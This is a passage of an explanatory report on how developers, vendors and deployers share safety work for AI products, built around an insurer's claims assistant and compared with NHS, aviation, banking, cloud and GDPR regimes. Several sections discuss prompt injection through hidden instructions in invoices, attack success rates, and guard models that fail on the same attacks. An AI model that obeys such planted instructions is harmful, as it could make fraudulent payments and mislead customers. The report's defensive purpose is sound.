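HubSpot, for example, sells Breeze, a product businesses use to build their own agents. It publishes its compliance certificates and reports that an outside firm tested Breeze's security, but gives neither the method nor the results. The researchers also found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent. An insurer would need to establish whether one exists before the agent was connected to a payment system.

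A gap in the index means the researchers found nothing public, though the company may still have done the work. The researchers didn't test the agents, and companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. Some vendors may share results privately, so deployers have reason to ask.

### What outside comparisons add

Independent testers can give every model the same tasks, which makes their results easier to compare than those in developers' own cards. In Gray Swan's prompt injection competition, for example, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant of 13 models and 8.5% against the least resistant.

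A gap this wide is useful for drawing up a shortlist, and a vendor that proposes one of the weakest models should have to explain why. But Wan and colleagues warn that public model rankings are often flawed, and even a sound score doesn't predict how often the claims assistant will fail.

An average failure rate can hide the situation that matters to a deployer. Suppose a test covers 40 situations that count equally. A model that fails 20% of the time in one of them and never in the other 39 would average 0.5%. If that one situation resembles claims handling, a model with a worse average could be the safer choice for handling claims.

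A public comparison might instead measure a model's tendency to guess. The tester takes the questions that the model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

This rate doesn't measure how often the model answers correctly, which depends on the documents the vendor supplies. Suppose model A guesses on 60% of the questions it can't answer correctly, but answers 99% of the insurer's questions correctly because the vendor's software finds the right policy passage. It gives wrong answers to 0.6% of questions, or 60 of the insurer's 10,000 a day. Model B guesses on only 10% of the questions it can't answer correctly, but has a poorer search tool and answers 90% of the insurer's questions correctly. It gives 100 wrong answers a day and passes another 900 questions to staff. Model B does worse for the insurer despite scoring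 far better in the public comparison. Both models would exceed the insurer's limit of one misstatement in 1,000 replies.

### Why developers withhold information

Competition partly explains why developers withhold information. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies regard their spending on computing power as an advantage over rivals, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data. These are understandable reasons to keep training details private, which the insurer has little use for anyway, but poor reasons not to disclose that a model misreads handwritten dates. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose almost everything, though IBM may have had less to protect, since it estimated that its model cost only $10 million in total.

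Fear of lawsuits is a harder problem. A company that publishes a failure rate gives an injured customer evidence that it knew about the fault. Wan and colleagues think this helps explain why companies say more about their models' capabilities than about the models' risks.

Security is a good reason to delay disclosing some details, such as the exact wording of an attack that still works. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) would let developers leave such details out of public documents, especially if auditors or bodies that share security information receive them. The insurer needs a private warning that identifies the affected versions and what to switch off, but it doesn't need the wording of the attack.

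Developers can also fairly object that they don't know how customers will use a model. Barrett and colleagues recommend that an organisation take on a risk-management task if it has enough information or ability to act, or much more of either than others in the chain. On that principle, the developer can't be expected to test the model on flood claims, but it can report how the model responds to hidden instructions in documents, and the vendor can report what its product does with attachments.

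Some companies don't want to do the work. One that declined to take part in the transparency index told the researchers that its team was too busy. Another argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that serve businesses, which is odd because the top-scoring company serves businesses.

### Confidential access, standard summaries and contracts

If the vendor's full test report contains secrets, the simplest solution is to share it confidentially. The vendor could let the insurer's security staff read the report under a non-disclosure agreement, or let an outside assessor read it and confirm the main results. With an assessor, the insurer would still have to trust a summary of evidence it can't see.

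A standard summary would reduce the workload. If every vendor filled in the same two pages, using the six headings in the first table, each could write one set of answers for all its customers, and the insurer could compare three products in an afternoon. Each answer should state what the vendor tested, on how many cases and on which version, because a claim such as "robust against prompt injection" needs evidence such as "14 successes in 2,000 attempts". The EU AI Act already requires companies to share some documentation with each other, but an insurer may need more than the legal minimum.

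Summaries go out of date, so the contract also has to cover changes and warnings. Suppose the developer takes two days to tell the vendor about a weakness, and the vendor takes five more to tell the insurer. The assistant will handle 70,000 messages before the insurer can react. If the contract requires the vendor to pass on warnings within a day, that falls to 30,000. An insurer that buys a finished product usually has no contract with the developer, so it depends on what the vendor has negotiated.

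A small insurer may not be able to get such terms on its own. A trade association could draft one set of clauses for its members, similar to the purpose-written clauses Powell and Oswald recommend for national security customers. If a vendor still refuses to name the model or give notice of changes, the insurer can buy a different product or keep the assistant away from payments.

### What deployers should report back

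Developers lack information too. Even IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the transparency index, disclosed that deployers don't tell them enough about how much people use their models and for what. A developer can't warn customers about a risky use if it doesn't know anyone has tried it.

The insurer should tell the vendor what the assistant does and when that changes, for example if it starts to handle life insurance as well as motor claims. The insurer should also report any safeguard it has switched off. It should pass on results that nobody else in the chain can see, such as a refusal that an ombudsman later overturned, and ask the vendor to forward to the developer those that seem to come from the model.

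When developers report failures, they need to include the number of cases checked, because twelve wrong refusals in 6,000 claims is a rate of 0.2%, but twelve in 600 is 2%.

Insurers may hold back reports, partly because patterns in their claims could help a rival set its prices. The contract can allow the vendor and the developer to use the reports only to find and fix faults. It can also forbid them to train on the reports or to share the reports with competitors in a form that identifies the insurer. It should require the vendor to tell the insurer what it found and changed, because otherwise the insurer can't know when it is safe to restore payments.

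## How do medicine and transport divide safety work between makers and operators?

The insurer has to negotiate for its vendor's safety evidence, but a hospital in England can ask for it under an NHS standard. DCB0129 covers the company that makes health software, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys it. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that any health organisation planning to adopt a product can request the maker's safety documents and should receive them. The NHS advises organisations not to adopt technology that fails to meet the standards.

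### Two safety cases for one product

The maker and the hospital follow much the same procedure. Each appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, who reviews and approves the safety work. Staff then write a hazard log, which lists the ways the product could harm a patient. Each entry gives the cause, the possible harm, its severity and likelihood, the controls that reduce the risk, and the risk that remains. Finally, each organisation writes a safety case, in which it uses the log and the test results to argue that the product is safe enough for its stated use.

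An AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, might mistake a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. The maker could reduce this risk by linking every sentence in the draft to the part of the transcript it came from. But the maker can't force doctors to read the draft, so its safety case has to assume that they will, and it has to make the hospital responsible for ensuring it.

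The hospital starts from the maker's log and checks whether its assumptions hold on the hospital's own wards. Suppose the scribe writes 1,000 notes a day and makes this mistake in ten of them. If doctors catch 95% of the mistakes, as the maker assumed, one wrong note enters the records every two days. If doctors in a busy clinic catch only 80%, two enter every day. The hospital would then need another control, such as a second check on every new diagnosis, or it could keep the scribe out of that clinic. The hospital also adds hazards to the log that the maker couldn't have known about, such as an old records system that sometimes files a note under the previous patient's name.

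The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since changed the law so that future versions can bind health bodies and, since February 2026, IT suppliers. The consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*, the official register's page for DCB0160.

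NHS England also held 11 focus groups in 2025 with makers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted clinical risk management to be mandatory and listed AI among the gaps in the standards. They also thought the NHS does too little to check compliance.

### What the NHS says about AI

Khozam (2025), in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, argues that the two standards suit software with fixed rules. They assume that a system behaves consistently, that testing reveals all the risks and that live use resembles the tests. Khozam, a pharmacist who runs electronic prescribing at a London NHS trust, thinks AI breaks all three. The criticism is fair, and the third assumption had already failed for Epic's sepsis model. But it is a better reason to keep the hazard log open after launch than to give up on safety cases. The focus groups also found no existing standard that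 could replace these two.

NHS England has kept the two standards for AI scribes and added to them. Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, updated in July 2026, requires hospitals to complete their own DCB0160 documents and make sure the supplier has completed its DCB0129 documents. Suppliers are not exempt during trials, which can last at most four months. NHS England warns that products built on language models can acquire unintended functions, and that a doctor may unintentionally prompt a scribe to do more than its maker designed it to do. It also tells hospitals to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the maker.

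A national register of AI scribe suppliers saves some work, but hospitals still have to read the suppliers' evidence. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and does not endorse any supplier.

Hospitals have to do even more when a scribe falls outside the rules for medical devices. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces those rules, clarified in July 2026 that some scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Scribes intended to support diagnosis or treatment are devices, and their makers must by law monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. Makers of other scribes have no such duty under the device rules, so the hospital may be the only organisation looking for errors.

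An update can also turn an ordinary scribe into a medical device, for example by adding suggested treatments. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter also signed by the MHRA's chief executive, tells hospital boards to secure contract rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including whenever the supplier updates the AI model. This clause is the letter's most useful for an insurer, because it gives the hospital a say when an update means old test results no longer apply.

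It is unclear whether local organisations can do all this. When asked in Parliament in March 2026 about support after deployment, the health minister Baroness Merron said that local NHS organisations are responsible for monitoring AI tools (Merron, 2026, *NHS*). A National Commission set up by the MHRA received 761 responses to its call for evidence. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules are enough to ensure safety and performance.

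The Commission reported in September. It proposed that contracts between makers and healthcare providers list the risk controls each side commits to, partly so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden after launch (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October but still has to put them into effect (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026).

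### A safety case for the claims assistant

The insurer can structure a safety case the same way. Its main claim has to name the use, the limits and the version, because the evidence covers only those. It might read: "Version 3 of the assistant is acceptably safe to answer 10,000 customer messages a day and to pay claims of up to £500 without approval." Three other claims would support it, shown here with invented evidence.

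| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant misstates cover in fewer than one reply in 1,000 | Experts graded version 3's replies to 3,000 past messages and found no misstatement |
| One fraud or mistake can't cause a large loss | The payment system rejected every test payment above £500 and every one that broke the caps per claim, per bank account and per day |
| The insurer will notice failures and can stop them | Reviewers caught 90% of planted failures, a manager disabled payments within five minutes in a drill, and handlers settled a day's claims by hand |

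Part of the evidence comes from the vendor's own safety case. Suppose the vendor's hazard log includes the risk that the assistant quotes last year's policy. The vendor controls this risk by limiting searches to documents that were in force on the date of the accident. That works only if the insurer uploads each new policy on the day it takes effect, so the insurer copies this duty into its own log and names the person who does it.

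Suppose the insurer's lawyer finds that the contract lets the vendor replace the model without notice. That should block the launch, because the experts graded replies from version 3 and their results could stop applying the day after launch. The payment caps would still work. Monitoring would help, but slowly. If the new version misstated cover in 1% of replies, the monthly alarm, set to go off at 12 misstatements in the daily samples, would take about six days, and by then 600 replies would have been wrong.

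The insurer could wait until the vendor agrees to a fixed version and advance notice of changes. Or it could narrow the main claim to cover an assistant that only drafts replies, with a handler approving each one. It would then need evidence that handlers catch enough of the mistakes.

A safety case can also make people wrongly confident that a system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger of fuel leaking near a very hot pipe. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe, and they left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. The insurer should therefore give the search for blocking doubts to someone who gains nothing from the launch.

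### How aviation divides the work

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate before airlines can carry passengers in a new model of airliner. A regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines the design, the maker's calculations and the results of ground and flight tests before granting one. The maker needs further approval for significant changes to the design.

An airline needs a separate air operator certificate, for which it has to show the regulator that it has suitable manuals, trained crews, maintenance arrangements and managers who answer for each of these. The maker writes the maintenance instructions, and the airline makes sure approved engineers follow them. An airline can pay a contractor for repairs, but it remains responsible for the condition of its aircraft, much as a bank remains responsible for work it outsources.

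When a fault appears in service, the maker may send airlines a bulletin recommending an inspection or repair. If the regulator decides that the fault makes the aircraft unsafe, it issues an airworthiness directive. Airlines must then do the work by a deadline or stop flying the affected aircraft.

Regulators and makers also need information from airlines. In Britain and the EU, pilots, engineers and other staff must report certain kinds of incident within 72 hours, and their employer then has another 72 hours to pass the report to the regulator. The law protects people who report honest mistakes from punishment at work, with exceptions for wilful misconduct and gross negligence. Without that protection, an engineer who fitted a part wrongly would have good reason not to report it.

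### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to make the plane handle like its predecessor. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct any malfunction, and the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

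On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Its crew lacked information that Boeing had. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same plane and survived by switching off the motor that moves the tail. Indonesia's accident investigators found that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the sensor. They also found that the earlier crew's report left out important details, so the airline's engineers did not understand how serious the fault was.

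Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive with instructions for pilots on how to respond to the symptoms. The directive did not name MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines a few days later. In December the FAA estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

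An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The pilots had switched off the motor as the procedure required, but could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. Telling operators about the system was necessary but did not make a dangerous design safe. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide. Before the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often it could act, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

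An AI vendor repeats Boeing's mistake if its safety case relies on handlers to catch forged invoices but nobody tells them that an invoice can contain hidden instructions. The vendor should tell handlers what this failure looks like, then test whether they catch it in the few seconds they normally spend on each payment.

### Britain's law on self-driving vehicles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility similarly for self-driving vehicles on roads in Great Britain. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. According to the law firm CMS's guide, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives while the self-driving feature is engaged.

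For journeys with nobody on board who is responsible for taking over the driving, the Act provides for a licensed "no-user-in-charge" operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The self-driving entity is responsible if a driverless taxi runs a red light because its software misread the signal, while the operator is responsible if the taxi breaks down across a junction and control room staff ignore it for an hour. One company can hold both roles.

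The Act also addresses the central failure in the 737 MAX case. A self-driving entity or licensed operator can commit a crime by giving the authorities false safety information or withholding information it must provide.

Most of this division is not yet in force. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's July summary, reports that much of the Automated Vehicles Act still depends on further regulations. The government was still consulting on the safety principles, which aim for vehicles at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Restrictions on calling a vehicle "self-driving" in advertisements take effect on 7 January 2027. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* gives 2027 as the date for implementing the whole Act.

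Under one part that is already in force, companies have been able to apply since 15 May 2026 for permits to run passenger services with automated vehicles, although the section on civil penalties for breaking the permit rules is not yet in force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. London's first robotaxi service did not use this permit scheme. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that the cars, which the British company Wayve runs with Uber, have private hire licences, so the law requires a human driver.

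The permits need the consent of local authorities, who can raise questions that a test of the vehicle's driving would not answer, such as whether it works well as a taxi for a wheelchair user. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) covers congestion, access for disabled passengers, passengers' personal safety and how the vehicles behave around emergency services.

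### Which practices work for AI?

Aircraft and medical devices have a defined purpose, change slowly and usually go to operators that a regulator has approved. A general-purpose model may have none of these advantages, so some of the practices above suit AI better than others.

| Practice | Use with AI |
|---|---|
| Linked safety cases and hazard logs | Works for a product with a stated use |
| A named safety officer | Works in any organisation with someone competent to do the job |
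| Approval of a design before sale | Works for a narrow product, but poorly for a general-purpose model |
| Re-approval after changes | Works if the customer can stay on a fixed version |
| A calculated rate of catastrophic failure | Works for limits that ordinary software enforces, but not yet for a model's judgement |
| Binding safety notices | Works if somebody knows who runs the affected version |
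| Compulsory incident reports | Works if staff can recognise a failure and report it without fear |

A regulator can test an airliner against its purpose of carrying people between airports. The claims assistant also has a specific purpose, but a general-purpose model does not. The comparison with aircraft therefore fits the vendor and the insurer better than the model developer, which can supply evidence for many safety cases but can't write one that covers every use. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, proposes a question for hospitals that works equally well for insurers: "Is this system being used safely, here, by these people, for this purpose?"

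The system's purpose also has to stay fixed. A hospital scanner can't take on an unrelated task because a user asks, but an insurer's claims assistant might give legal advice if a customer asks for it. The insurer needs to test how the assistant handles requests outside its stated use, and should list a helpful answer to such a request as a possible failure in its hazard log.

Aviation's safety calculations are harder to transfer. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the shortcut used for the insurer's tests, a maker would need three billion flight hours without such a failure to prove this from flight experience alone. Makers instead measure how often parts fail and calculate how often they would fail together. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will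 fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

Two language models rarely offer that kind of independence. Suppose the assistant follows 10% of planted instructions and its guard model misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 1% of attacks succeed, but if both models learned from similar text and fail on the same attacks, 10% succeed. The insurer has to test the two together to find out which figure is closer, whereas a payment cap works regardless of what caused the models to fail.

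Approving planned changes in advance weakens the objection that AI systems change too quickly for this approach. The National Commission concluded that current device rules suit products that stay largely the same, and that regulators need ways to authorise planned changes in advance. An insurer can do something similar by contract. It could accept in advance any update that passes its 1,000 saved cases and breaks no hard gate, and require a revised safety case for any update that adds a tool or a new kind of claim.

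AI deployment differs most from medicine and transport in licensing. An airline has to prove its competence before it carries passengers, but a business can connect a chatbot to its customer records without first doing the same. Some deployers, such as insurers, already answer to a regulator, while a small online shop may have nobody who could write a hazard log. The vendor's default settings are such a shop's main protection, so a vendor that sells to small shops should keep the riskiest functions off until the customer asks for them.

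Binding notices would need an authority to issue them and a way to find every affected system. Regulators can trace every 737 because each aircraft has a registration, and a vendor can contact its paying customers. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no list of who runs it, so it can only post a public warning, which attackers might read before deployers do.

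## How do banking, cloud computing and data protection treat reliance on suppliers?

A bank, like an airline, needs a licence, and it can't pass the duties that come with it to a supplier. Banks bought statistical models and rented computers long before anyone sold a language model, so their regulators have had time to decide how much a bank should know about technology it didn't build.

### How banks check models

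In April 2011 two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They used "model" in the statistical sense, to mean a method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. They warned that a bank can lose money if a model contains an error or if staff use a sound model for the wrong purpose.

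The regulators expected each bank to keep an inventory of its models and to have people who had not built a model, and did not depend on it, validate it. These validators would examine the theory and data behind the model and compare its predictions with what happened later, and they needed enough authority to get it changed. The regulators also expected banks to monitor each model for as long as they used it and to review it at least once a year.

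Models bought from vendors were not exempt. The bank had to ask the vendor how the model worked, what it was for, how it had performed in tests and where it was weak. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank had to rely more on its own tests. It also needed a plan in case the vendor withdrew the product.

A bank can learn a lot about a secret model this way. Suppose a vendor's model predicts that 100 of 5,000 borrowers will default within a year, and 150 do. If defaults are independent, chance alone would usually move the total by about 10 either way, so an excess of 50 is strong evidence that the model is wrong for these borrowers or that the economy has changed. A claims assistant is harder to check because no later event automatically reveals that it misstated a policy, so somebody has to read its replies.

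On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as more closely tailored to each bank's size and risks. The consultancy Management Solutions, in *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, considers the core of the old framework intact. The new guidance still covers the validation of vendors' products.

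But the agencies left out generative AI and agents, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Their definition of a model still covers a conventional credit score built with machine learning, but not a chatbot that discusses the same loan. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise any bank for departing from it. The agencies also planned to ask the industry how banks use AI, including agents.

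*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in the trade newspaper American Banker, complains that bankers must now work out for themselves how to handle AI agents. Vendors may notice the gap too, because banks' service providers had also relied heavily on the old guidance, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A bank that asks a chatbot vendor for validation evidence can no longer point to an American model-risk document that covers the product.

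Britain took the opposite approach. Its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, issued principles in 2023 that apply whatever the technology and deliberately take account of AI, as Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) explains. Applying them to other companies' products has proved difficult. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, surveyed financial firms in 2026. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports these results:

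| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Most important AI systems that come from third parties | 53% (35% in 2024) |
| Firms with deep knowledge of the AI they built | 77% |
| Firms with deep knowledge of the AI they bought | 24% |
| Firms that rely on vendors' assurances and contracts for bought-in AI | 81% |
| Firms that find it hard to apply model risk principles to vendors' models | 54% |

Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and their answers were self-reported. If anything, firms had reason to overstate how well they understand their systems, so the 24% figure is unlikely to be too low.

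### Why the bank stays answerable

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that a sister company, SABIS, had built and would run. The system failed at once, and many customers couldn't access their money. TSB took until December to return to normal. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, partly for managing its supplier badly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to supervise the outsourcing properly.

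TSB's customers had a contract with the bank, not with its supplier, SABIS. The bank had chosen SABIS and decided when to switch. If responsibility moved with the work, a bank could shed its riskiest duties by paying another company to perform them, possibly one that no financial regulator supervises.

This reasoning assumes that managers can foresee and control what they are answerable for. Reed and colleagues argue that autonomous agents weaken both abilities. They cite the FCA's Mills Review, which foresees that the regulator may be unable to identify a person responsible for an AI system's decisions. For now, firms are responding by restricting their agents. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Financial Times report, 80% of firms in the British survey had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy.

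### When many banks depend on one supplier

Suppose 40 banks each rely on an AI model that has a 1% chance of a serious fault on any given day. If the banks all use different models and the faults are independent, five or more banks will have a fault on the same day about once in 56 years. If they all use the same model, all 40 will have a fault together about once every 100 days. Each bank faces the same 1% risk in both cases, so it can't tell the difference from its own records.

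A bank may not know that it shares a model with its rivals, because the model may be built into software it bought from another company. It can arrange a backup supplier, but if the other 39 banks have chosen the same one, that supplier may not have enough computing power for them all. Only someone who can see every bank's arrangements can spot this shared dependence.

Ordinary technology suppliers already cause failures of this kind. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside provider, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). In the British survey, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported.

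Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must record their technology suppliers in a register. For important functions, their contracts must let the firms and their regulators inspect the supplier, and must give the firms a workable way to leave. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the European supervisory authorities then collected the registers to find suppliers on which much of the industry depends. They named 19 in November 2025. These include cloud companies, data centres, network operators and makers of financial software, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *DORA* (2025).

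A lead overseer can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. A supplier that obstructs the overseer risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. But the overseer can't order a supplier to adopt a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can make financial firms stop using the service, which could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that risk managers also question how much control European regulators will have over American cloud companies.

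Britain's version, the critical third parties regime, comes from a 2023 Act. The Treasury may designate a supplier only if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The regulators can then set and enforce rules for the supplier, rather than only make recommendations. The first four designations, of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies, took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three payment and software firms on 17 November, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

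Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models, but they are listed as suppliers of cloud services, and British oversight covers only the services that the financial system depends on.

That may change. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 said AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future but gave no date, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

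Designation would help with some AI failures more than others, because both regimes are about resilience, meaning whether a service keeps running and recovers from an attack. An overseer could ask a developer how banks would cope if a model went offline for two days. It would have less reason to ask how often the model invents an exclusion in an insurance policy. Under both regimes the bank or insurer remains responsible for managing its suppliers, so it would still have to find out for itself how often such errors happen.

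### Who secures what in the cloud

Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, divide security work with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. The division depends on what the customer buys.

| Part of the system | Rented computers | Rented platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
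| Application | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Data, accounts and access rights | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Customers can easily overlook the last row. The provider will give data to anyone whom the customer's own settings allow in, so storing it with a large and competent company does not by itself make it safe.

Capital One, a large American bank, kept customers' records in Amazon's cloud. In March 2019 a former Amazon employee found a badly configured firewall that the bank ran there and used it to obtain temporary credentials. These gave access to far more files than a firewall needs, and the intruder copied data on about 106 million people. The bank learned of the theft four months later, from a stranger's email. The OCC fined Capital One $80 million in 2020 for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved major systems to the cloud.

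The customer was responsible for both the firewall's settings and its permissions. But the provider, Amazon, could have made the mistake less dangerous. Later that year it introduced a stronger check on requests for such credentials, though at first customers had to choose to require it. Even a clear division of responsibility can therefore leave the customer with work that the provider is better placed to make easy.

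### Attempts to write an AI version

Several organisations have tried to divide responsibility for AI in a similar way. Microsoft splits an AI service into the platform that runs the model, the application around it, and the way people use it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposed its own version in 2023. The Coalition for Secure AI, whose members include several large AI developers, has considered a proposal called *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, which divides the work among customers, service providers and model providers. The proposal calls the service providers "deployers", although under the EU AI Act the deployer is the customer.

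| Layer | Work in the proposal | In the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Decide on appropriate uses, manage users and the organisation's own risks | The insurer sets the £500 cap and decides who can open a customer's file |
| Service provider: application | Deliver the product and red-team it | The vendor attacks the assistant with forged invoices |
| Service provider: platform | Run the software that hosts and adapts models | A cloud company keeps one client's data apart from another's |
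| Service provider: infrastructure | Run the computers and networks | The same cloud company replaces failed machines |
| Model provider | Establish where the model and its data came from, red-team the model, disclose what customers need to know | The developer reports how often planted instructions succeed |

The drafters list the service providers' duties together, so the split among those three rows is one reasonable reading.

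As in cloud computing, the division of responsibility depends on what the customer buys. An insurer that builds its own assistant takes on the responsibilities in the application row, and one that also runs a downloaded model on its own machines takes on those in the platform and infrastructure rows too.

The drafters concede that AI's layers are less distinct than the cloud's and that agents act across the boundaries between organisations. They also wonder whether the scheme is too complex to use. The lack of distinct layers is the most serious difficulty. An engineer can check whether an operating system has the latest security update, and the table above shows whose job it was to install it. But when the assistant wrongly refuses a storm claim, the vendor's instructions, the insurer's documents and the model may all have contributed, and each company can claim that its own layer worked.

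A chart of this kind is still useful before a purchase, because the insurer and the vendor can go through it line by line to find the jobs that each had left to the other. The result is not binding until they put it in a contract.

### Controllers and processors

Data protection law does bind both sides. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has largely kept, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data for the controller. For customers' messages, the insurer is normally the controller and the vendor is its processor. The cloud company and the model developer may be further processors, which the vendor can use only with the insurer's permission.

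The GDPR prescribes much of the contract between controller and processor. The processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data secure, help the controller answer people who ask to see or correct their data, and delete or return the data when the service ends. It must also give the controller the information needed to show compliance, and allow audits. If data leaks, the processor must tell the controller without undue delay, and the controller then generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator.

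The controller can't blame its software for a decision, as the Dutch tax authority found. Over more than a decade, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay years of childcare benefit. From 2013 it scored applications for risk using a program that learned from past cases, and one of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff weren't told why a score was high.

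The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That December, the Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, in the scoring program and elsewhere. It held the finance minister responsible as data controller, even though the program had determined automatically how to weigh the inputs. Software caused only part of the harm, since officials also applied harsh repayment rules to small paperwork errors.

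The tax authority ran its own system, so the case doesn't show what happens when a supplier produces the score. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on that in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A vendor that sells insurers a fraud score could be in the same position if claims handlers almost always follow it, and the insurer would still be responsible too.

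### When the supplier learns from the data

A supplier can hold both roles if it also uses the data for its own purposes. A developer that uses a customer's message only to write the reply is a processor, but if it also trains its next model on the message, it becomes a controller for that use. The insurer then needs a lawful reason to pass the message on for training, and its customers need to know about it.

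Other uses are harder to classify. A developer might keep messages for 30 days to detect misuse, which protects both its clients and itself. It might also use them to measure errors without training on them. The developer's legal role depends on who actually decides why and how the messages are used, even if the contract calls it a "processor".

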